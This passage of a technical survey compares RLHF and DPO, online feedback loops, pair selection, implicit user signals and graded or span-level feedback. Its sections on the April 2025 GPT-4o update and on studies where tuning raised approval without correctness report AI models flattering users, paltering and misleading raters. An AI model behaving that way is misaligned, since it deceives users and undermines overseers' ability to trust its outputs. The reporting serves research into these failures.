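
1. Developers compute the reward model from the comparisons, so by the data processing inequality it holds no more information about preferences than they do.
2. During reinforcement learning the policy writes new responses, but the reward model scores them. No person judges them, so they add nothing about preferences.
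3. DPO uses the same comparisons without the intermediate step, and under the conditions above it has the same optimum.
4. Two-stage methods nevertheless tend to do better, as Swamy and colleagues note from academic, industrial and open-source comparisons. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) likewise found that DPO consistently improved when an explicit preference model, fitted to the original comparisons, labelled new responses for it.

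All four can be true, because the inequality limits what an ideal statistician could learn from the comparisons, and a real training run extracts only part of that. The puzzle is why a run would extract more when it uses a reward model.

To study this, Swamy and colleagues tuned Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and removed as many differences between the offline and online methods as they could. The reward model and the policy started from the same supervised checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons, and both methods trained the policy with the DPO loss. In the offline method, the policy trained directly on the human comparisons. In the online method, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training from the supervised checkpoint beat offline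 training by 10 to 12 points of win rate, whatever fraction of the dataset the team used. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, with no new human labels.

They then went through the available explanations:

- **Better regularisation.** Offline DPO may fail to keep the policy near the reference model, as in the A/B example. But both versions used the same regulariser, and the gap remained. Earlier work had also added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without closing it.
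- **Easier optimisation.** Redundant examples can make a problem easier to solve, as extra filled-in squares do in a Sudoku. The team nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training and saw almost no improvement.
- **Broader training data.** Reward models might make better use of comparisons between responses from many sources. The team therefore built a dataset from the supervised model's own summaries, with GPT-4o as the rater. Online training still improved the offline DPO policy.
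- **Better generalisation.** Reward models did rank unfamiliar summaries better than implicit rewards did. They were also better on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, which leaves open why two networks with the same starting point and the same data should differ.

The third test is ambiguous. When the offline data came from the supervised model itself, online training from that model only matched offline DPO, as one would expect if much of online training's usual advantage came from training on the policy's own responses. Swamy and colleagues doubt that training on such responses helps in itself, because the reward model's labels for them contain no new human judgement, but their data do not rule this out.

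Their explanation is that judging can be simpler to learn than generating. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, fitting a reward model finds a simple judge, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple judges. DPO, by contrast, searches among all policies. This does not violate the data processing inequality, because the bias towards simple rewards is an assumption added in training, not information from the comparisons.

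A two-word example shows why a policy might be harder to learn than a reward model. Suppose a response earns a reward of 2 if its second word is right and 0 otherwise, whatever its first word is. The reference model produces the right second word 90% of the time after "Six" and 10% of the time after "About". At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each first word by the average of exp(reward) over the words that could follow it, divided by Z. That average is 6.75 for "Six" and 1.64 for "About", so the odds of "Six" must rise by a factor of about 4. A reward model only has to learn which second words are right, but a policy trained with DPO also has to learn how the reference model tends to continue after each first word and, in a long response, after every token.

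If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. For two-word summaries, where there is almost nothing to plan, online training added at most about 1 point of win rate. In the other, they replaced the rater with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary's wording reappears in order. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training added nothing here, although another pass of offline DPO still raised the score a little, so the policy had room to improve.

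The ROUGE-L result also has a more mundane explanation. A reward model that cannot infer the reference summary produces inaccurate labels, and training on those does not help. Other evidence for the theory is indirect. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as ones of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. If the theory is right, the gap should also vanish with unlimited data. It did not shrink at any size the team tried, and they take this to mean that the dataset is still far too small. They claim only to have found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

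### Which method wins when the models or the data fall short

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that the networks can represent the right answer. They give both methods unlimited comparisons between responses from the reference model and measure success by the true average reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the true optimum? | Result |
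|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | Two-stage is at least as good, sometimes strictly better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, sometimes strictly better |
| No | No, and both have the same limits | Equal |
| No | No, and one is more flexible | Either can win |

The second row is the least obvious. Suppose the policy cannot distinguish B from C, so training has to raise or lower the probability of both by the same factor, and let C's reward be 10 instead of 2. In their fixed mix of three to two, B and C have an average reward of 4.6. With an exact reward model and β = 1, the two-stage policy gives B or C 99% of the time. DPO is trained only on the raters' choices. Raters prefer B to A 73% of the time and C to A almost always, which averages to 84%, so the DPO policy gives B or C 84% of the time. Its objective is 3.61, compared with 3.92 for the two-stage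 policy. DPO scores lower here because choices understate strong preferences, as in the 70–30 example.

Shi and colleagues also analyse online DPO, which in their version gets fresh labels from the raters rather than from a reward model. It can outperform both methods when the two networks have the same limits, but it does not always close the gap in the second row.

Shi and colleagues find another advantage for the reward model when data is limited. They construct a task with a two-token response, in which the value of the first token depends on only k of its d features. With n comparisons, the squared error of a reward model can fall in proportion to (k log d)/n. For DPO the error is at least proportional to d/n, because its implicit reward also depends on what the reference model is likely to write next, which may involve every feature. If 4.2% to 7.5% of LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features matter,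 a range they quote from earlier work, DPO has 1.6 to 2.9 times the error, ignoring constants.

That gap is modest, and the proof relies on an estimator that caps the number of features it uses, which is generally hard to compute. The practical alternative has an error bound that shrinks only with the square root of n. DPO's lower limit applies when n is at least around d², and at that size the practical estimator's guarantee is worse than DPO's.

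Experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) agreed with the theory. Freezing half of the policy's layers favoured the two-stage pipeline, and weakening the reward model favoured DPO. When the team cut the number of comparisons from 9,000 towards 1,000, separate reward models ranked responses better than DPO's implicit rewards did.

### What the second stage brings in

Swamy and colleagues kept everything else equal to isolate the effect of training a separate reward model first. Developers usually don't, and then the inequality no longer applies, because it assumes no new input. A reward model can be larger than the policy or trained on other data, in which case it adds information about which responses are better that was in neither the policy nor the comparisons. Reinforcement learning can also use unlabelled prompts, which carry no preferences but focus training on the questions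 that matter. Sampling fresh responses from the policy lets the reward model score the mistakes the policy currently makes, although those scores may be wrong.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured several of these influences separately. They started from Tülu 2, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters that had been through supervised fine-tuning. It scored an average of 56.8 over 11 benchmarks.

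| What changed | From | To | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, with DPO | Chatbot Arena 2024 | UltraFeedback | 51.5 → 61.0 |
| Algorithm, on UltraFeedback | DPO | PPO | 61.0 → 62.2 |
| Reward model, with PPO | 13 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | 62.2 → 62.8 |
| Unlabelled prompts, with PPO | UltraFeedback | Mixed with mathematics and code | 62.8 → 62.4 |

The first row compares the worst and best of 14 datasets, so it exaggerates how much a sensible developer could gain. Still, a poor choice of comparisons lowered scores far more than a poor choice of algorithm. Over five datasets, PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse on truthfulness (by 2.5).

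The larger reward model was clearly better at choosing responses. When it picked the best of 16 from the supervised model, the average score on the long-form tasks was 61.1, compared with 56.9 for the smaller one. Only a fraction of that improvement remained after PPO, mostly in mathematics, where accuracy on the GSM benchmark rose from 53% to 58%. Using prompts that matched the test helped. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM's own training set, accuracy reached 62%, up from 46% for the supervised model. The smaller UltraFeedback reward model did worse on prompts unlike those it had been trained on.

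In a further test on Llama 3 8B, PPO scored 64.9 or 65.8, depending on the size of the reward model, and DPO scored 64.1, although the paper's text states that DPO did better. Adding the mixed prompts in this test cut the PPO score from 65.8 to 58.9, so unlabelled prompts can also lower performance.

These models are now old. More recently, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared DPO with an objective it calls "direct reward". It reports results for Qwen and Gemma models tuned on HH-RLHF, starting from either the released instruction-tuned model or a supervised one. The table shows how often each tuned model beat the released model, without counting ties.

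| Model and starting point | DPO | Direct reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen, supervised | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| Gemma, supervised | 54.2% | 75.9% |

Direct reward did better than DPO in three of the four cases, but DPO had the best result in the table. Counting ties as half a win doesn't change the order in any row. The tuned models were compared only with the released model, not with each other, so the differences between columns compare the two methods only indirectly. If direct reward means tuning against a reward model's scores, as the name suggests, then which approach does better depends on the model and on where training starts.

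*LSC-DPO* (2026) notes that DPO is also prone to overoptimisation. One reason is that when each pair has a single label, no pair has conflicting labels, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. A network flexible enough to fit each pair separately could push the rejected response's probability towards zero at any value of β. A reward model can be overconfident in the same way, but its scores are finite when its training stops, and the KL penalty then limits how much they can change the policy.

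### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons together

DPO merges the last two stages of the pipeline but leaves the first separate. Demonstrations therefore shape the reference model but not the reward model, even though they also show what people consider a good answer. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, train the reward model on both demonstrations and preference comparisons. Their method, AIHF, alternates between two steps. It trains the policy against the current reward model, for instance with PPO. It then trains the reward model to score the preferred response in each comparison above the rejected one, and each demonstration above the policy's own attempt. When the policy writes like the demonstrators, the demonstrations' effect on the reward model's updates averages out to zero.

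The staged version doesn't account for how much evidence each source provides. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. Of 1,000 demonstrations, 800 give B, so the reference model gives B with probability 0.8. A wins three of only four comparisons, so its fitted reward is log 3 ≈ 1.1 points higher than B's. Standard tuning at β = 1 multiplies the reference odds for B, 4 to 1, by 1/3, which lowers B's probability from 80% to 57%. According to the formula that Li and colleagues derive for this simple setting, the joint method pools the counts and gives B a probability of (800 + 1)/(1,000 + 4), or about 80%.

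When comparisons are scarce, a developer could raise β to keep the tuned model closer to the reference model, but would have to guess how much. Pooling demonstrations with comparisons assumes that people write and choose according to the same preferences and with the same care. A thousand hasty demonstrations could outweigh a few careful comparisons. AIHF includes a weight on the demonstrations, which the developer has to set.

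In experiments with Pythia policies of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, AIHF scored higher than RLHF on an independent reward model across several ratios of demonstrations to comparisons. In the 1-billion-parameter test, AIHF also stayed closer to the supervised model. However, the 10,000 demonstrations were preferred responses from HH-RLHF, which language models had written, so they were not a separate record of what people write. AIHF also did best on six benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Li and colleagues call one of the comparison models there, Zephyr, the RLHF model, but Ivison and colleagues list Zephyr among models trained with DPO, so AIHF's better results than Zephyr's are not evidence against the two-stage pipeline.

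In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) use demonstrations instead of comparisons. They apply inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. They train a reward model to score demonstrations above the policy's current responses, then train the policy against it. They report better results than supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

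Zeng and colleagues also report better results than SPIN, which applies the DPO loss to pairs of a demonstration and the model's own response, without a separate reward model. This raises the same puzzle, because the demonstrations are the only human input in all three cases. Swamy and colleagues prove that for a linear version of SPIN, the model's own responses contribute nothing on average and the updates equal those of supervised fine-tuning. If the gains Zeng and colleagues report hold up, they must come from how the separate reward model generalises from the demonstrations, not from extra information about what people want.

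## Feeding the tuned model's answers back into the collection of feedback

New comparisons from raters add information about what people want, which a reward model's labels for new responses do not. Many developers therefore collect comparisons in rounds, each time asking raters to compare responses from the latest tuned model.

Collecting feedback on the tuned model's answers adds a route from the policy back to the raters. When developers collect comparisons only once, an error in the reward model can harm the policy but can't affect the data. In a loop, the error also changes which responses raters see next. This helps with responses that the reward model overrates, because the policy produces them often and raters can mark them down. Underrated responses are a bigger problem, because the policy stops producing them, so raters can't correct the error.

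Suppose that, by chance, the first round gives A, B and C fitted rewards of 0, 1 and −2, so that C, the best response, looks like the worst. Of the pairs drawn from the reference model, 32% compare C with A or B. Tuning on the wrong rewards with β = 0.5 lowers C's probability to 0.0013, and only 0.27% of pairs from the new policy compare C with another response. The fit predicts that raters prefer C to B 5% of the time, but they actually do so 73% of the time, so those few labels would contradict it and further rounds could eventually correct the error. With β = 0.1, C's probability falls to about 6 in 100 trillion, and no realistic number of rounds would correct the error.

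### Choosing which responses to compare

Most developers draw both responses in each pair from the current policy. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes DPO learn in a slightly wrong direction. DPO corrects a pair in proportion to the error in the predicted choice probability. Improving the objective that developers care about, true reward minus the KL penalty, requires correcting it in proportion to the error in the reward gap. The two corrections differ when the predicted gap is wide, because the logistic curve is flat there. Around a gap of two points, a small error in the gap changes the probability only 42% as much as it does around a gap of zero.

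PILAF compensates by showing raters more pairs with wide predicted gaps. Half the time, both responses come from the current policy π. Otherwise, one response comes from π⁺ and the other from π⁻:

π⁺(y) ∝ π(y) exp(r̂(y)) and π⁻(y) ∝ π(y) exp(−r̂(y)),

where r̂ is DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). The first distribution exaggerates the changes that tuning has made, and the second partly undoes them. For the A/B/C policy tuned with β = 1, π⁺ has probabilities of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, while π⁻ is the reference model. Comparisons of A with C rise from 19% to 30% of all pairs.

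In the theoretical version, the share of these special pairs and the weight in the loss both vary by prompt. Feng and colleagues prove that the loss gradient then points in the direction that most increases the true objective, apart from a second-order error. The practical version fixes the share at half and approximates π⁺ and π⁻ one token at a time. Generating a pair takes 1.5 times as much computation on average, but the method needs no extra labels.

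The tests used Llama 3.1 8B with β = 0.1, and another reward model rated the responses. In the iterative test, the policy generated a large batch of responses before each round of training. In the online test, it generated new ones at every step. "Best and worst of 8" selects responses by implicit reward. "Hybrid" pairs a response from the policy with one from the reference model and uses a modified loss.

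| Sampling method | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Online: reward | Online: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −4.96 | 21.50 |
| Best and worst of 8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −5.54 | 12.35 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −6.42 | 16.46 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −4.88 | 15.42 |

PILAF had the highest reward in both tests, and the best value of reward minus 0.1 times KL. In the iterative test, it reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. The rater followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the theory assumes, and also scored the results. PILAF does little to raise the probability of responses that have become very unlikely. At β = 0.1, if a response's probability has fallen to a thousandth of its reference value, π⁻ only about doubles that probability.

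Another approach is to collect feedback on pairs for which the reward model is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much several reward models disagreed, but choosing pairs this way made results worse on some tasks. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, estimate uncertainty from one model. They treat the roughly 512 weights of its last layer as uncertain, with a normal distribution that is wider in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss. For each prompt, the method draws one set of weights from this distribution and picks the response that scores highest under it. The second response is either another strong candidate or the one that makes the predicted outcome of the comparison most uncertain, and a setting α mixes the two criteria.

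Cercola and colleagues used a Pythia model with 70 million parameters as the reward model, and PairRM, a public preference model, in place of a human rater. After 1,400 comparisons, accuracy on new pairs, averaged over three runs, was 59.7% with the best α and 56.1% with ordinary sampling. After 3,500 comparisons, it was 63.5% and 54.9%. The size of this larger gain is doubtful because it comes from a single run, in which ordinary sampling did worse than it had with fewer labels. Still, all five values of α beat ordinary sampling in both cases. The study did not evaluate the language models tuned with these reward models.

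*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulates how well different schemes recover the hidden values of 100 items from noisy comparisons as the labelling budget varies. The paper's adaptive scheme, Swiss InfoGain, works in rounds, like some chess tournaments, and pairs the items whose result is hardest to predict from earlier results. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Borda–Copeland, which compares every item with every other and counts wins, needed more than 15,000 to clearly beat it. A Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500, and matched Borda–Copeland at about 20,000.

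One adaptive scheme, random rounds followed by a Swiss tournament, did worse at around 550 comparisons than a Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs. The simulation also differs greatly from reward model training. At the largest budget, each item took part in 400 comparisons, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared.

All three studies used simulated raters, so these gains may be smaller with real people. Methods that select pairs with unpredictable outcomes may choose responses that raters struggle to tell apart or disagree about. Collecting more labels on those pairs may be expensive and still not settle which response is better.

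### Why a greedy loop can work

Most loops are greedy, meaning that they fit a reward model, tune the policy against it with a KL penalty of weight β, and draw the next pairs from the tuned policy without deliberately exploring. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, shows how the KL penalty can provide enough exploration. If all fitted rewards lie between −B and B, the tuned policy gives each response at least exp(−2B/β) times its reference probability. Raters therefore keep seeing every kind of response that the reference model produces, and their choices keep providing evidence against wrong reward functions.

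Kang measures regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest, and proves that the expected total regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. Earlier work measured how far the whole policy was from the optimum π⋆ and proved only that the total grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. Kang's criterion requires only that the right response rank first, without the accurate probabilities for all responses needed to match π⋆.

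The proof assumes that the true reward function is one of the candidates, that every candidate scores its best response above the rest by a minimum margin, and that each fit is exact. Its limit also worsens quickly as β falls. For B = 2, the factor exp(−2B/β) is 0.0003 at β = 0.5 and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at β = 0.1, and the proof squares it because a comparison needs two responses. A loop could recover from the mistake about C at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.1 recovery would take too long to be practical, even though the theorem still holds.

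Kang's simulation used weak tuning (β between 1/3 and 1) and six responses that were equally likely under the reference model. Regret was close to zero well before the 100th of 200 rounds. Language models have far more possible responses, many of them very rare. Kang also proves that learning is fast, without the exponential factor, when comparisons are drawn once from the reference model. The theory therefore explains why a greedy loop needn't fail, but not why it should beat collecting comparisons once.

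### When fixed data work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources of data in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. They tuned three models with DPO for one or two rounds. Each round used either fixed responses from UltraFeedback or on-policy data, meaning responses generated by the model at the start of that round. PairRM labelled both. The table gives win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, corrected for length.

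| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then fixed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama did better in every case with on-policy data, meaning its own responses, while Phi-2 did better with fixed data. Zephyr benefited most from fixed data followed by its own responses. Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied responses to learn what raters like, and later needs good ones to refine its behaviour. A weak model may produce few responses worth imitating.

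To test this, researchers trained Zephyr on responses from Llama, which were better than the fixed ones but less varied. In the first round, Llama's responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the fixed data. When the first round used fixed data, a second round on Llama's responses added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more fixed data. Zephyr's own (on-policy) responses added 12.5 points in that second round, although Llama was still the stronger model, so quality alone doesn't explain the advantage of on-policy data.

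Sun and colleagues suggest using the preference model before each round to compare the policy's responses with the fixed ones on the same prompts, then training on whichever set wins more often. This check identified the better data for all three untuned models. It failed for Zephyr after a round of on-policy training, when it selected on-policy data although fixed data raised the win rate more (8.5 points against 5.5). On-policy data can also seriously damage a strong model. With a different training loss, a round of on-policy data after fixed data cut Llama's win rate to 12.7%.

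### Clicks, ratings and silence

When users rate, copy or share a deployed chatbot's answers, those actions can serve as feedback. These signals are easy to collect, but neither the users who send them nor the answers that prompt them are a random sample. Suppose that users like 60% of factual answers and 60% of conversational ones, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the conversational ones. The copy rates are then 30% and 3%, and a reward model that treats every uncopied answer as a failure will learn that users dislike conversation. The lack of a copy is also weaker evidence of dislike for conversational answers, since users liked 59% of the uncopied ones, compared with 43% of the uncopied factual answers.

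Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a copy as the joint result of liking an answer and being inclined to act. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate p, the chance that the user likes the answer, and another to estimate t, the chance that the user acts. If there was no copy, the probability that the user liked the answer anyway is

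p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

The formula gives the 43% and 59% above. ImplicitRM trains the preference network on these probabilities instead of counting silence as dislike, then recalculates them as both networks improve.

Wang and colleagues prove that the correction is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right. But copy rates determine only the product of p and t. A 30% rate fits p = 0.6 with t = 0.5 and p = 0.3 with t = 1 equally well. Separating the two requires further assumptions, such as limits on what the networks can represent. A small survey asking silent users what they thought would be more direct.

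The team created implicit feedback by hiding labels in three public datasets. ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 28%, 48% and 75% for the best competing methods and 12%, 15% and 55% when silence counted as dislike. Tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the corrected rewards raised its score on a safety benchmark from 0.84 to 0.93, as scored by an AI judge. Real users could be harder to model, because the method assumes that copying always means approval and people also copy by mistake.

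### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even if a correction recovers exactly what users like, users may like answers that are bad for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time,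 so the contribution of the ratings is unknown. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A weak KL penalty magnifies small differences in reward, so even a slight bias towards flattery in the ratings could make the tuned model more flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives general conditions linking preference data to bias in the reward and drift in the model's behaviour.

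The checks before release also relied partly on user feedback. OpenAI's trials with a small group of users measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and those users seemed to like the new model. A bias in user ratings can raise both the reward in training and the score in such a trial. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery and released the update because of the positive results. OpenAI later said it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

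### Approval without correctness

The GPT-4o episode had no control group, but experiments have shown a similar gap. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that tuning raised human approval by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points in two question-answering tests and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely rose. For the first question-answering test, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 in the true reward alongside the 9.4-point rise in approval. Raters also became more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer. When models tuned on a reward for actual correctness were wrong, they misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

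*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a later test of how answers mislead. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the tuned model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Approval can rise in this way without any new false statements, so checking only factual accuracy could miss the change.

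### When people's preferences change too

In those experiments, people misjudged answers against a fixed standard. A chatbot that people use every day could also change the standard. The preferences p_H that the pipeline tries to reproduce would then depend partly on the policy's past output.

Suppose users' preference for flattering over candid answers, measured in reward points, is f − 0.5, where f is the share of flattering answers among those they recently received. The reference model gives both kinds equally often, and developers retune it with β = 0.1 after each round of feedback. If f starts at 0.4, users slightly prefer candour, the next model flatters them less, and f settles at about 0.007. If f starts at 0.6, it settles at about 0.993. In both cases fresh comparisons would confirm that the final model matches what users now prefer, but this doesn't show that the model has served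 the preferences they had at the start.

This example shows only that such a loop is possible. The swapped choices in Wu's experiment suggest that people form some preferences while answering, but don't show that their tastes change lastingly. OpenAI's remark about interactions that evolve over time could reflect changes in users' preferences or novelty wearing off. To measure the effect, a developer could randomly assign people to different versions of a model for several months, then ask them all to compare the same new responses. A difference between the groups would show that the model had changed their preferences, though not necessarily for the worse, since people who learn to check sources may also come to prefer different answers.

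## Collecting richer signals than a choice between two answers

More comparisons add more labels, but each label still records only a choice between two responses, which is at most 1 bit. A rater who has read two long answers usually knows more than that. They could report how much better one is, rank several answers, mark the bad passages or explain what is wrong with them, and the website can log how long they took. These methods can record more information from each rater, but none of them improves a careless judgement.

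### How much better?

Suppose a rater perceives the true gap between two responses plus logistic noise, and answers "much better" if the perceived gap exceeds 2 points and "slightly better" otherwise. If an engineer knows that the responses are one point apart but not which is better, this grade conveys 0.19 bits about the order, slightly more than the 0.16 bits from a plain choice. The grade has a larger advantage over a plain choice in conveying the size of the gap. If the engineer knows the order but thinks gaps of 1 and 3 points are equally likely, the grade conveys 0.17 bits about the size, compared with 0.07 for a plain choice.

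The size of a preference matters when raters differ. In the 70–30 example, A won the pooled vote although B had the higher average value. With grades, raters would call B much better in 25% of judgements and A much better in only 19%. Fitting a single gap to these grades puts B ahead by about 0.05 points, which understates the true lead of 0.2 in average value but ranks the two responses correctly. This works only if "much better" means the same thing to both groups.

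In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models using this approach, known as ordinal regression. They model the probability that a grade lies above a threshold ζ as σ(gap − ζ), and learn the thresholds along with the rewards. They report results that match or beat those of earlier methods. Their models predicted the grade to within one level on about 85% of new pairs, but this test is lenient because it accepts up to three grades as correct.

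According to Lambert, the most common practice is to discard the grade and keep only which answer was preferred. Developers who use the grade have mostly adjusted the Bradley–Terry loss by hand. The table's example is a pair with the top grade that the reward model orders correctly, with a predicted gap of 1.

| Treatment of the top grade | Loss at a gap of 1 | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
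| Ignore it | 0.31 | None; wider is always better |
| Subtract a margin of 3 from the gap | 2.13 | None; wider is always better |
| Multiply the loss by 3 | 0.94 | None; wider is always better |
| Treat it as a 95% chance of winning | 0.36 | 2.9 |

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) argues that the margin heavily penalises a pair that the model already orders correctly. It favours multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference, partly because this gives less weight to slight preferences, on which raters make more mistakes. The practical gains from margins seem small. Llama 2 used a margin, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing improvements. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which calculated the strength of each preference instead of asking raters, found that a margin helped when applied to all the data, but that a margin alone added little on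 the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences.

Grades might also help to separate a small gap between responses from a noisy rater, which choices alone cannot do. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) treat each grade as a known margin in points and examine when the margins determine a prompt's noise scale. Suppose response C is slightly better than B, B is slightly better than A, and C is slightly better than A, with a margin of 1 each time. The first two margins sum to 2, but the margin between C and A is only 1, and this mismatch determines the scale. If C were much better than A, with a margin of 2, the margins would add up and the scale would stay undetermined. The result also assumes that the model's score for each comparison is known.

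Most prompts in the data have only one pair of responses, so a trained network predicts the noise scale from the prompt. A Llama 3.1 8B model tuned this way beat one tuned with ordinary DPO in 65% to 68% of comparisons scored by a reward model. The method also corrects for response length, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the grades.

### Ranking several responses

A ranking of k responses has k! possible outcomes, so it conveys at most log₂(k!) bits, which is 2.6 bits for three responses and 18.5 for nine. Nine responses form 36 pairs, but ranking them conveys less information than 36 independent labels could, because the order of some pairs follows from the order of others. For example, if a rater puts C above B and B above A, then C must be above A.

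The Plackett–Luce model, the usual extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings, assumes that the rater picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on, with the probability of each pick proportional to exp(reward). With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the rater produces the correct order 49% of the time. Suppose an engineer knows these three rewards but not which response has which. One ranking provides 0.62 bits of information about the assignment. Three comparisons, one for each pair and each by a different rater, provide 0.73 bits, but 13% of the time they form a cycle, which is impossible in a ranking.

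The ranking looks more informative per response read, at 0.21 bits against 0.12 for the three comparisons. It requires reading three responses, while the comparisons require six readings in total. The advantage may not last for long lists, which are hard to keep in mind.

Errors within a ranking are also correlated. A rater who misreads one of nine responses may misrank it against up to eight others. The InstructGPT team found that mixing all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together in training.

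*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) shows how much the information in pairwise outcomes overlaps. Fifty paintings form 1,225 pairs, but ranking them takes at most 214 bits of information. Scores computed from 612 of the pairs had a rank correlation of 0.986 with scores computed from all of them. A vision-language model judged these pairs, and people may be less consistent.

### Marking parts of a response

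A comparison of two long answers doesn't show which passages decided the choice. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better response. On average they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per response. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, which produced a chain of versions.

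The team tuned the same model on pairs built in different ways. Four people compared the resulting models on 40 new prompts, and the team converted their verdicts to Elo ratings.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Rater's choice between two responses | 277 | 1465 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original and final version | 277 | 1612 |
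| Neighbouring versions, sampled | 277 | 1620 |
| Neighbouring versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The best method beat plain choices by 169 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 73%, but the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from 4 to 247 points. Using nearly five times as many pairs added only 14 points, which is well within the noise.

Each training pair still consists only of a winner and a loser, but it preserves the rater's detail because the two versions differ mainly in the passage the rater disliked, much as pairs in tree-based data share an opening. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody measured how much each edit improved the response, and that a half-edited version may be inconsistent and worse than the original. They also found that DPO sometimes failed badly on these near-identical pairs, and used a different loss for them.

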